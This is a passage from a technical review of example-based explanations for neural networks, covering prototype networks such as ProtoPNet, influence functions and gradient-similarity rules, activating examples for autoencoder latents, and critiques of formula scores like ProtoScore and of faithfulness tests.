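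None of the three objectives includes the network f, so any link to f has to come from the extractor. If the distance or kernel is computed on a hidden layer of f, the examples show how f arranges the class in that layer, but f does not use them to make predictions. Kim and colleagues classified new cases by the nearest prototype, with competitive accuracy, but that classifier is separate from f.

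### Networks with built-in prototypes

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares images with prototypes as part of its own computation. Each prototype is part of a training image, such as a bird's head, so the user learns which part of the new image resembles which part of a training image.

The extractor, or backbone, consists of the convolutional layers of a standard image network plus two small extra layers. It turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each describing roughly one patch of the picture. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of the 200 bird species in their main dataset, or 2,000 in all.

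For each prototype, the network computes the squared Euclidean distance d to all 49 patches and turns it into a similarity

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that keeps s finite when the patch and the prototype coincide. A distant patch scores close to 0. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which indicates how strongly the prototype is present somewhere in the picture. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. If ε is negligible, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31, so the logarithm turns a sixteenfold difference in d into less than a threefold difference in score.

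The final classifier computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores for each species. For a picture of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity scores included 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing. The explanation layer therefore consists of the prototype comparison and the weighted sum, and the examples take part in the prediction.

Training has three stages, which can repeat:

1. The backbone and the prototypes train together while the final weights stay fixed, at first at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the loss includes a term that pulls some patch of each image towards a prototype of its class, and another that pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes.
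2. Each prototype moves to the nearest patch vector from the training images of its own class. Until this projection, a prototype is an arbitrary point in the latent space with no picture to show. Afterwards it is exactly the embedding of a real patch.
3. The final weights train while everything else stays fixed. A penalty pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero, since Chen and colleagues want to avoid reasoning of the form "this is species X because it doesn't look like species Y".

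The projection could damage the classifier. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move only a little, and some other conditions hold, the score of the correct class falls by at most

m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

where m′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, controls how far they may move. The score of any wrong class rises by at most the same amount. With ten prototypes per class, this bound lies between 6.9 and 8.1 for every possible δ, so the theorem protects a prediction only if the top class leads by about 14 points or more. It also assumes that the weights between prototypes and other classes are zero, but the first projection happens while they are still −0.5. Whether projection is harmless in practice is therefore an empirical matter.

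On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary version of the same network with two older backbones, by 1.5 points with VGG16 and 2.9 with VGG19. It was less accurate with two ResNets (by 3.1 and 3.5 points) and two DenseNets (by 0.3 and 2.1). Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but an explanation then draws on 6,000 prototypes instead of 2,000.

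The backbone and prototypes are trained together, so replacing the backbone means training new prototypes too. This makes it harder to tell which part is responsible for a good explanation than it is with a neighbour search.

Many variants followed. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 papers from 2019 to 2025 on such networks, which it calls part-prototype models. Of these, 42 dealt with images. Much of the work tries to reduce the number of prototypes, because a fixed set per class contains many duplicates. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes from a common pool. ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree that checks for one prototype at a time. PIP-Net can withhold a prediction when it finds no convincing match. ProtoConcepts shows several patches for each prototype to make it easier to guess what the patches have in common.

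In the original ProtoPNet paper, the final weights linking a prototype to other classes start negative and a penalty only pushes them towards zero, so a ProtoPNet can end up with some negative evidence in its sums. The survey instead describes the final weights as constrained to be positive.

Elhadri and colleagues think prototype-based models are not yet a competitive alternative to explaining ordinary networks after training. They take longer to train and need more tuning, and separate runs on the same data produce different prototypes. Nobody knows how to determine the best number of prototypes. The models also can't count how many patches match a prototype, because they keep only the highest similarity, which gives the same score for one matching patch as for five. The number of papers on these models peaked in 2023 and then fell, which Elhadri and colleagues suggest may be due to gaps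 in their search or to a lack of progress on these problems.

### Gradients as features

The methods described so far choose examples that resemble the input in some way. Gradient methods instead estimate how much each training case affected the prediction, because a case can affect it without resembling the input much, and a very similar case may have had almost no effect.

A network's parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss ℓ(x, y; θ) measures how badly it predicts label y for input x. The gradient G = ∇_θ ℓ(x, y; θ) lists how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, and this list serves as the representation of the case. Unlike an embedding, it depends on the label, so two identical scans with different diagnoses have different representations. A new input's true label is unknown, so Hanawa and colleagues use the label that the network predicts.

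Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a classic technique from statistics to ask how a prediction would change if one training case had been missing. Retraining the network without each case in turn would be far too slow, so they approximate the result. Suppose training case i gets a little extra weight ε. The best parameters then shift at the rate −H⁻¹Gᵢ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and the loss on the test input changes at the rate −G_test·H⁻¹Gᵢ. Removing one of n cases amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the test loss rises by about 1/n times

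G_test · H⁻¹Gᵢ.

This product is the influence function. The factor 1/n is the same for every case, so it does not affect the ranking. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, explains that removing a case with positive influence should make the model less confident in its prediction, and removing one with negative influence should make it more confident.

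H has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters, so computing it in full is impractical. Koh and Liang developed a way to avoid this, but their method still requires a lot of computation. Hanawa and colleagues left influence functions out of their experiments on a network with 2.2 million parameters because the calculation took too long. The derivation also assumes that training has found the parameters that minimize a smooth, convex loss, which is not true of neural networks. Koh and Liang acknowledge this, but argue from experiments that the approximation is still informative.

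Two cheaper rules leave out H:

- Grad-Dot: G_test · Gᵢ
- Grad-Cos: cos(G_test, Gᵢ)

Grad-Dot estimates how much the loss on the test input would fall if the trained network took one more small training step on case i. This differs from estimating the effect of removing the case and retraining.

For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that the formula splits into two factors:

Grad-Dot = (r·r′)(x·x′).

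Here r is the classifier's error: its predicted probabilities minus the correct answer (1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others). The first factor compares the errors, and the second measures resemblance. The same formula applies to a neural network if we consider only the final layer's weights and let x be the embedding that enters that layer.

Suppose a network embeds each scan as a point (x₁, x₂), and its final layer computes a score of x₁ − x₂ for "benign" and x₂ − x₁ for "malignant". The test scan is at (2, 0), and the network assigns "benign" a probability of 0.98. The training set has three scans.

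| Training scan | Embedding | Label | Probability given to that label | Distance | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (2, 0.1) | Benign | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.999 |
| E | (1, 2) | Benign | 0.12 | 2.24 | 0.063 | 0.447 |
| F | (2, 0.1) | Malignant | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.141 | −0.999 |

D resembles the test scan, but the network already classifies it confidently, so another training step on it would change almost nothing. E looks quite different from the test scan, but the network badly misclassifies it, and correcting that error would also raise the predicted probability that the test scan is benign. Grad-Dot therefore scores E about 20 times higher than D. F is exactly as close to the test scan as D, but training on its label would lower that probability, and it has the largest effect of the three.

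A doctor who wants to compare the new scan with similar ones should see D. An engineer looking for the data behind a suspicious prediction should see E and F, and might discover that F is mislabeled. Grad-Cos selects D, so although it is built from gradients, it behaves more like a similarity measure that also accounts for the label. It cannot indicate how large an effect was, because it divides out the size of the gradients.

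Even a correct influence score measures only the effect of removing a single training case. If the training data contains 20 near-identical copies of a scan, removing any one of them makes little difference because the other 19 remain. All 20 get low scores, although together they may be the reason for the prediction. All of these methods search for examples after the network has made its prediction. The training cases helped shape the network's parameters, but the network doesn't use them directly when it classifies a new scan.

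### Activating examples for a unit

When the examples are meant to explain a single unit, that unit is the last step of the extractor. The explanation layer sorts a large collection of inputs by the unit's activity and keeps the top ones, which are never used to make a prediction. For text, researchers usually record the activity at every word and display the surrounding passage with the active words highlighted.

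Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations from two image networks. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 learned from images alone. Both networks divide an image into patches, and the autoencoders were trained on the patches' activations, with 24,576 latents each. For each latent, the researchers looked at the highest-scoring patches in ImageNet-1K, a large set of labelled photographs.

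They also built a search that starts from a picture instead of a unit. The user selects some patches, such as the blue feathers on a jay's wing. The program adds up each latent's activity over those patches, picks the most active latents, and shows the images that activate each one most. If the other images all contain blue feathers, the user can guess that the network detected blue feathers in the wing.

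Two latents studied by Stevens and colleagues show why the choice of examples matters. One, in CLIP, responded to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then searched DINOv2 for a counterpart and found a latent that also responded to Brazilian pictures. But the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps, and they concluded that it did not reliably detect Brazil.

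In this case the top examples corrected a mistaken impression from hand-picked pictures, but they could also have created one. A researcher who saw only the lamps would probably have called the unit a lamp detector and missed its response to Brazilian pictures. The top examples depend on the collection, too. If it contains thousands of lamps and hardly any Brazilian flags, lamps have many more chances to reach the top.

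Showing only the passages that activate a unit most strongly can hide most of what it responds to. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 of a million passages. The 300 with the strongest activation mention traffic lights, and the other 9,700 mention various other red things. The top 20 passages, 0.2% of the active ones, will all be about traffic lights. A reader who sees only those will conclude that the unit detects traffic lights, which is wrong for 97% of the passages that activate it.

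One remedy is to sort the active passages by activity, divide them into ten groups of equal size (deciles), and show two from each. The reader still sees 20 passages, but on average fewer than one of them will be about traffic lights, and the redness becomes obvious. But most units are only weakly active on most of the passages that activate them, so the lower deciles may consist largely of faint, miscellaneous responses that have little effect on the network's output. The unit will then look less coherent than it is on the passages where its effect is larger. Sampling from equal intervals of activity, instead of equal-sized groups of passages, gives strong responses a larger share of the examples.

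Neither kind of sampling includes inputs that don't activate the unit, and these are often needed to tell two descriptions apart. "Brazil" and "South America" both fit the pictures that activated the CLIP latent, but Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag did not activate it, which ruled out "South America".

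## Can a set of examples be scored by a formula?

K-medoids, MMD-critic and ProtoDash can pick different examples for the same class, even from the same embeddings. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez proposed two formulas for comparing such sets without human participants, alongside the mutual-information scores they use for the extractor. They meant the formulas to narrow down which explanations are worth testing on people, not to replace those tests.

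### Non-representativeness and diversity

Let y* be the prediction to explain, f the model, and x₁ to x_N the examples in the explanation. The two scores are

non-representativeness = (1/N) Σᵢ l(y*, f(xᵢ))

diversity = (1/2N) Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over pairs of different examples.

The loss l is small when the model's output for an example agrees with y*, and d is a distance between raw inputs. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez treat low non-representativeness mainly as a sign of fidelity, and high diversity as a sign that the explanation applies broadly. The number of examples, N, measures simplicity, since fewer examples are easier to take in.

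Suppose a network classifies a picture as a 4, and the explanation consists of three other pictures. The network gives "4" a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 for these pictures. If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, the three losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.69. Non-representativeness is their average, 0.34.

If the distances between the three pictures are 4, 5 and 6, counting each pair once gives a diversity of 15/6 = 2.5, and counting each pair in both orders gives 30/6 = 5. The formula allows either reading, but the 2 in the denominator suggests the second, because it would cancel the double counting.

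### The Rotated MNIST test

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested the scores on a convolutional network that recognises rotated handwritten digits with 92% accuracy on test data. Each method selected six prototypes per digit, and the scores are averages over the ten digits.

| Method | Non-representativeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| K-medoids | 0.04 | 8.81 |
| MMD-critic | 0.30 | 9.59 |
| ProtoDash | 0.70 | 11.01 |

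They conclude that k-medoids gives the most faithful explanations and ProtoDash the most general ones. The k-medoids prototypes for 4 all have thin strokes and an open top, so a reader might think the network requires both. One of the MMD-critic prototypes has a closed top, which rules that out. This is a good argument for showing varied examples, although it comes from looking at the pictures rather than from the scores.

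The claim about faithfulness is weaker, because non-representativeness only measures whether the network gives the examples the right output. A network could classify two pictures as a 4 with equal confidence for unrelated reasons, and the score would be the same as if the reasons matched.

Non-representativeness also penalizes examples that expose the network's mistakes. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez praise the ProtoDash prototypes for suggesting that the network may confuse 7 with 2 and 4 with 5. If the network does misclassify those prototypes, they partly explain why ProtoDash scores worst on this measure.

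The average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. With the logarithmic loss, a digit would score about 0.70 if all six prototypes were borderline cases, each given a probability of 0.5 by the network. It would score the same if the network gave five of them a probability of 1 and made one serious error, giving the sixth a probability of 0.015. The paper doesn't specify which loss or distance it used, and it has no randomly chosen prototypes for comparison.

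### Set size, duplicates and pixels

If each pair counts in both orders, diversity equals (N − 1)/2 times the average distance between examples. An average distance of 4 gives a diversity of 4 for three examples, 10 for six and 18 for ten. In the Rotated MNIST test every set has six prototypes, so the methods' scores can be compared, and ProtoDash's prototypes are on average 25% further apart than those of k-medoids. But the scores of a set of three and a set of six would differ mostly because of their sizes. Showing every picture twice, with one pixel changed so that the copies count as different examples, would roughly double the score.

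Near-duplicates get a perfect non-representativeness score if the network classifies them with high confidence. The diversity score is supposed to detect such duplication, and it does when all six prototypes are nearly the same, but it fails when there are two groups of duplicates. Suppose the pictures of a class lie along a line of length 10. Six prototypes spread evenly along the line have a diversity of 11.7, while three copies of the picture at each end have a diversity of 15. The user sees only two distinct pictures in the second set, yet it scores higher on diversity and could also have a non-representativeness close to zero.

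Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, show the same flaw with 16 points in a square. The average distance is highest, at 0.91, when four points sit on top of each other in each corner, whereas a set that is intuitively more diverse scores 0.71. They propose that a diversity measure should satisfy three axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: increasing any distance between two items increases the score.
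- *Uniqueness*: a set scores lower with a duplicate than with any new item in its place.
- *Continuity*: the score changes continuously with the distances.

None of the 14 existing measures they examined satisfies all three. The sum of distances fails on uniqueness. They constructed two measures that pass, but both are NP-hard to compute, which makes them impractical for large sets. For each group size from two upwards, one of them finds the group with the largest product of distances between its members, then adds up these products. A variant uses the geometric mean of the distances instead of their product. For the two groups of duplicates on the line, this variant gives 10, because any three pictures include a pair at distance zero, so larger groups add nothing. The evenly spread set also gets 10 for its two end points, plus a positive amount for every larger group size, so it scores higher.

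The amount of computation hardly matters for explanations, because six prototypes form only 57 groups of two or more. But the axioms apply only to sets of the same size, so they don't justify comparing a set of three with a set of six.

Distance between raw inputs can also differ from distance in the network's latent space. Turning a picture of a 4 by 90 degrees changes many of its pixels, so the two versions may count as diverse even if the network represents them almost identically. Conversely, a small change in pixels can move a picture a long way in the latent space. For a given set of examples, the diversity score does not depend on the extractor, which is odd in a framework built on separating the extractor from the explanation layer.

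### Which formula matches the examples people choose?

Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, tested whether people choose examples that are far apart. They asked 24 adults to pick one, two or three pictures to teach someone to recognise an invented species of alien. The members of each species formed a continuous series between two different-looking creatures. People most often chose the midpoint when they could pick one picture, the two ends when they could pick two, and the ends plus the midpoint when they could pick three.

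Qiu and her co-authors then used four formulas to choose from the same pictures, with embeddings from two image networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. "Joint representativeness" is the k-medoids objective with cosine distance. The table shows how far each formula's choices were from people's choices, averaged over two measures, the pictures' distance from the midpoint and their spread. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

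| Formula | Two pictures, ResNet | Two pictures, ViT | Three pictures, ResNet | Three pictures, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average similarity to the species | 0.439 | 0.425 | 0.557 | 0.517 |
| Joint representativeness | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.055 | 0.033 |
| Sum of distances | 0.246 | 0.180 | 0.085 | 0.039 |
| Joint representativeness plus sum of distances | 0.143 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.040 |

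Choosing the most typical pictures one by one gave by far the worst match, because it returns several near-identical pictures from the middle of the series. The sum of distances did better, but joint representativeness beat it in every column. The best formula also depended on the extractor. For two pictures, it was joint representativeness alone with ResNet and the combination with ViT.

The experiment is small, and its categories vary along a single dimension with no outliers, so it is weak evidence about messy real data. It also measured which examples people would choose to show, not whether those examples would help a learner understand the species better.

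### ProtoScore

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, built a benchmark called ProtoScore for networks that classify with prototypes, mainly on time series such as heartbeats or sensor readings. It measures most distances in the latent space, the opposite of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's approach. They started from the Co-12, a list of twelve properties of good explanations from Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. That review covered more than 300 papers, a third of which had evaluated their explanations only with anecdotal evidence.

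ProtoScore covers seven of the twelve properties. Monke and colleagues leave context (whether the explanation suits the user's needs and expertise) and coherence (whether it fits what the user already knows) to user studies. They omit the other three. In their view, completeness is guaranteed when the prototypes are part of the model, composition is about presentation and so doesn't depend on the method, and controllability doesn't apply because users can't interact with current prototype models. They also add two properties of their own.

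To compute the scores, ProtoScore embeds the training data and uses k-means to divide each class into clusters. Several scores use the silhouette, a standard measure of how well a point fits its cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the point's average distance to its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. All distances in the table are Euclidean distances in the latent space.

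| Score | How ProtoScore computes it |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of inputs that get the same prediction as their prototype |
| Consistency | exp(−average distance between the prototypes and those of retrained models) |
| Continuity | exp(−average distance between an input's nearest prototype before and after adding noise) |
| Contrastivity | Average distance between prototypes |
| Covariate complexity | Silhouette of the prototypes |
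| Compactness | exp(−0.08(M − 1)) for M prototypes |
| Confidence | exp(−average distance from an input to its nearest prototype) |
| Input completeness (added) | Share of clusters with a prototype closer to the centre than the average member |
| Cohesion of latent space (added) | Average silhouette of the cluster centres |

Each score is meant to lie between 0 (poor) and 1 (best), and the total is the unweighted average of the scores. The compactness score is about 0.79 for four prototypes and 0.49 for ten, so using four instead of ten adds about 0.03 to the total.

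Monke and colleagues compared two methods, MAP and MSP. MAP trains an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it), finds prototypes in the compressed space with k-means, and trains a classifier separately. MSP trains the prototypes as part of the classifier, with a penalty that keeps them apart. The table covers the five datasets with two classes, where both methods used four prototypes. Each figure is an average over the four or five models trained for that method, recalculated from the individual scores. The last two columns leave out input completeness.

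| Dataset | MAP total | MSP total | MAP without input completeness | MSP without input completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer (semiconductor production) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| SAWSINE (simulated machine signals) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| ECG200 (heartbeats) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| FordA (engine noise) | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| FordB (engine noise) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

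MAP has the higher average total on every dataset, but on three of the five its lead is almost entirely due to input completeness. That score measures whether prototypes lie near the centres of k-means clusters, and MAP finds its prototypes with k-means. On ECG200, MAP models scored between 0.57 and 0.80 for input completeness, while four of the five MSP models scored 0. MSP may well be worse at covering the data, but a benchmark that used another clustering algorithm might show a smaller gap.

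The total can also seem acceptable when the most important score is poor. On FordA, the MAP models scored between 0.47 and 0.54 for correctness. FordA has two classes, so this is about what random guessing would achieve, and users can learn almost nothing from a prototype's predicted class about the prediction for the inputs it represents. The total is still about 0.60, partly because the same models scored 0.75 or 1.00 for input completeness. Monke and colleagues warn that the total can hide such weaknesses and that applications in healthcare or finance would need to prioritize correctness and consistency. They suggest letting users set the weights in future versions.

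The ProtoScore paper tests its scores by adding noise to 3% of the SAWSINE data. Correctness and confidence fell by up to three percentage points, as expected. But for one MSP model, covariate complexity, which is meant to measure how clearly the prototypes represent separate concepts, rose from 0.67 to 0.74. The test shows that the scores respond to a change in the data, but not that they track the quality of explanations.

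More formulas would not solve the weighting problem. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) uses 22, of which 13 are new to the field, including the ratio of negative to positive weights in the final classifier. It evaluates prototype quality using only the five prototypes that match an image most strongly, because a user would see only a few.

### Measuring a latent space with its own distances

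Most of ProtoScore's formulas depend on distances that the encoder produces. Suppose we divide every embedding by 10 and adjust the later layers to compensate. Every prediction, cluster and prototype stays the same, so the user sees the same explanation. But every distance shrinks to a tenth, which raises the scores for consistency, continuity and confidence and lowers the score for contrastivity.

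For the first MAP model on ECG200, consistency would rise from 0.28 to 0.88 and confidence from 0.67 to 0.96, while contrastivity would fall from 0.43 to 0.04. The total would rise from 0.65 to 0.70, moving the model from last to first among the five MAP models. Monke and colleagues describe some of these distances as normalised, but the printed formulas do not correct for the scale of the latent space. The two methods also differ in the number of embedding dimensions, which on these datasets is 20 for MAP and 4 for MSP.

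This change does not affect the silhouette or input completeness, because they compare distances with each other. An encoder that stretches some regions more than others can still distort both scores. According to *Latent Space Cartography* (2019), training most generative models encourages such uneven stretching. A thin strip of latent space at the boundary between two categories may correspond to a vast empty region of the data space. Two prototypes on either side of such a strip look close together, although hardly any real data lies between them.

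*Pulling back information geometry* (2021) explains that many different latent spaces can describe the same data equally well, so no reasonable measurement should depend on which one training found. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) proves that Euclidean distances can be independent of this choice only if the surface on which the model places its data has no curvature.

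The usual remedy is to measure distances after decoding. Suppose an autoencoder has a one-dimensional latent space, and its decoder turns z into z³. The latent points 0, 1 and 2 are evenly spaced, but they decode to 0, 1 and 8, so the second step is seven times as long as the first. With more dimensions, the distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest path between them, where a path's length is the sum of the changes in the decoded output along it. Relabelling the latent points doesn't affect this distance. ProtoScore already requires a decoder, so it could measure distances this way, though this would take more computation. However, this method compares pixels or sensor readings again, and these comparisons may have little to do with which inputs the classifier treats as similar.

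If a network classifies by distance to its prototypes, those distances are part of its computation, so they are still a sensible way to compare two sets of prototypes in the same latent space. Using them to compare two encoders is a problem because each encoder measures distance differently. Cohesion of latent space has this problem. It is also somewhat circular, because ProtoScore picks the number of clusters that gives the best silhouette and then uses the silhouette to grade the result.

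### Do formula scores agree with users?

Neither Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez nor Monke and colleagues compared their scores with users' judgments. The closest evidence comes from counterfactual examples, which resemble an input but get a different prediction. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowd workers' preferences matched proximity, a standard formula score, in only 63.81% of cases. Picking at random between two options would match in 50%.

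*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Liedeker and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is (seven levels) and whether a patient has heart disease. An algorithm generated counterfactuals, such as a mushroom with a few features altered so that the classifier changes its answer. The study used 85 counterfactuals, with 30 each for mushrooms and obesity and 25 for heart disease. Each of 167 participants rated 12 of them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, which gave about 24 sets of ratings per counterfactual. The five ratings were closely related, so the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

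They compared the ratings with seven formula scores:

- *Sparsity*: how many features changed.
- *Proximity*: how large the changes were in total.
- *Closeness*: the average distance to the five nearest training cases.
- *Diversity*: how independent the changed features are of each other (not how varied a set of examples is).
- *Oracle score*: how confidently two different classifiers assign the counterfactual to the new class.
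- *Trust score*: how much closer it is to training cases of the new class than to those of any other.
- *Completeness*: how much of the importance of the classifier's top five features belongs to the features that changed.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (r = 0.31), explaining about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in size. Some correlations within single datasets were much stronger, but some were negative and others positive. Sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings in the mushroom dataset (−0.38 to −0.64), while diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively with ratings in the obesity dataset (0.37 to 0.52). No correlation was significant in the heart disease dataset. About six of the 126 within-dataset correlations would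 pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no score had any connection with the ratings.

The direction of the correlations is also unclear. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes to the mushrooms. But participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. Understandability averaged 1.87, the lowest of the five qualities, which makes it the best rated on the original scale. That is plausible for a short table with the changes highlighted. If the correlations also use the original scale, people preferred more and larger changes, and a higher trust score went with worse ratings. Either way, the relationships differ between datasets.

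Combining the scores didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven, using five kinds of statistical model to predict the ratings of counterfactuals held back from training. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average rating, and negative for worse predictions. The mean R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five. The paper gives details for one case, in which random forests predicted satisfaction ratings for heart disease. There, 95 of the 127 combinations beat guessing the average, but the mean R² was only 0.07. The best combination used three scores and reached 0.33, and adding more scores made the predictions worse. Some of that 0.33 is probably luck, because it was the best of 127 attempts on 25 counterfactuals.

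Liedeker and colleagues blame the scores, but the small samples may be partly responsible. For heart disease, each model learned from only 20 counterfactuals at a time, which is very few for combining seven scores. Participants also often disagreed in their ratings, and this noise weakens any correlation. The researchers calculated that their study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within a dataset. A formula good enough to replace users would probably have stood out on all three datasets, but the study could easily have missed one that was only useful for discarding bad explanations before testing with users.

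## Do the examples reflect what the model computes?

Non-representativeness only measures whether the network gives the examples the right output. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the model, the input or the training data and checking whether the explanation responds as it should.

### Three minimal tests

Hanawa and colleagues had no standard test of faithfulness or plausibility, so they set three minimum requirements for a relevance rule. They reject any rule that fails one of them, but a rule that passes all three may still be poor.

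- *Model randomisation*: rank all the training cases by relevance to a test input, first with the trained network and then with one whose parameters are random. The rank correlation between the two lists should be close to zero. If the lists are almost the same, the rule ignores what the network learned.
- *Identical class*: the top-ranked training case should belong to the class that the network predicts for the test input. Users would make little sense of "this is a cat because a similar picture was a dog".
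- *Identical subclass*: merge the original classes at random into two new ones and train a network to tell these apart. The top-ranked case should then come from the same original class as the test input. If cats and frogs both end up in group A, the explanation for a cat should be another cat.

Only the randomisation test concerns faithfulness. The other two concern plausibility, because people tend to stop trusting an algorithm that seems to make mistakes. Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, using neural networks and logistic regression. The class and subclass columns below give the average share of test inputs that passed. The standard deviations, shown after ±, mostly reflect differences between datasets and models.

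| Extractor | Rule | Randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Distance | Failed | 0.615 ± 0.261 | 0.644 ± 0.264 |
| Raw input | Cosine | Failed | 0.669 ± 0.248 | 0.621 ± 0.242 |
| Raw input | Dot product | Failed | 0.336 ± 0.187 | 0.346 ± 0.201 |
| Last hidden layer | Distance | Passed | 0.880 ± 0.106 | 0.631 ± 0.237 |
| Last hidden layer | Cosine | Passed | 0.888 ± 0.098 | 0.636 ± 0.234 |
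| Last hidden layer | Dot product | Failed | 0.579 ± 0.344 | 0.284 ± 0.122 |
| All hidden layers | Distance | Failed | 0.848 ± 0.128 | 0.691 ± 0.211 |
| All hidden layers | Cosine | Failed | 0.871 ± 0.110 | 0.738 ± 0.166 |
| All hidden layers | Dot product | Failed | 0.630 ± 0.353 | 0.488 ± 0.267 |
| Gradient | Influence function | Passed | 0.372 ± 0.270 | 0.309 ± 0.174 |
| Gradient | Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 ± 0.309 | 0.659 ± 0.266 |
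| Gradient | Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 ± 0.103 | 0.180 ± 0.076 |
| Gradient | Grad-Dot | Passed | 0.701 ± 0.287 | 0.403 ± 0.131 |
| Gradient | Grad-Cos | Passed | 0.996 ± 0.009 | 0.753 ± 0.196 |

Relative influence is the cosine version of the influence function. The Fisher kernel resembles the influence function but replaces the matrix of second derivatives with the Fisher information matrix.

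Grad-Cos had the highest average on both plausibility tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. The influence function did surprisingly badly. With a small convolutional network, the function's top-ranked training case had the right class for 9% of MNIST digits and 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Picking a training case at random would do about as well, since both datasets have ten classes.

### Why some rules fail

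The influence function, the Fisher kernel and Grad-Dot are all dot products of some vector φ computed for each case, and dot products reward length. An unsuitable case j beats a suitable case i whenever

‖φⱼ‖ cos(φ_test, φⱼ) > ‖φᵢ‖.

If φⱼ is 20 times as long as φᵢ, a cosine just above 0.05 is enough. Hanawa and colleagues found that very few CIFAR-10 training images had such long vectors, but these rules chose them repeatedly for test images of every class.

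The cases with the longest gradient vectors tend to be those the network predicts badly. Such a case can strongly affect a prediction whatever its class. A low score on the class test therefore means that the influence function is a poor way to find similar cases, though it could still estimate influence well.

Replacing the dot product with the cosine removes the effect of vector length. This raised the average class score from 0.372 to 0.779 for the influence function and from 0.226 to about 0.96 for the Fisher kernel. But on CIFAR-10 with the small convolutional network, the influence function's score rose only from 0.10 to 0.12, so length can't fully explain the low scores.

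Grad-Cos also has an advantage on the class test, because it knows the labels. For a linear classifier it equals

cos(r, r′) cos(x, x′),

where r is the classifier's error, as in the formula for Grad-Dot. The first factor is never negative when two cases have the same label, and it can be negative when the labels differ. Distances between embeddings don't use the label at all. If we simply discarded every training case whose label differs from the prediction and then took the nearest of the rest, we would score a perfect 1 on the class test with any extractor, even raw pixels.

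The subclass test is harder to pass this way. Hanawa and colleagues report that the error factor alone did no better than chance on it. The best rule that doesn't use labels, cosine on all hidden layers, scored 0.738, close to Grad-Cos at 0.753.

### Why passing is not proof

The randomisation test only requires the ranking to change when the network changes. A rule that shuffled the training cases at random for each network would pass it. The Fisher kernel also passed, although its top-ranked case had the right class less than a quarter of the time.

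A rule can also do well on the class test without using the model. Distance between raw inputs scored 0.93 both on MNIST with the convolutional network and on Segment, a dataset of image measurements. If a network grouped cats with frogs, a frog would be a faithful explanation for a cat, but the subclass test could penalise it. Hanawa and colleagues plotted the hidden layers to check whether their networks separated the subclasses, and saw fairly clear clusters for MNIST and for TREC, a set of questions, but only vague ones for CIFAR-10 and for AGNews, a set of news articles.

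Failing the randomisation test isn't conclusive either. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that even untrained networks gave informative estimates of which training cases matter. A trained and a random network may therefore agree partly because of the architecture and the data, which also shape the trained network's predictions.

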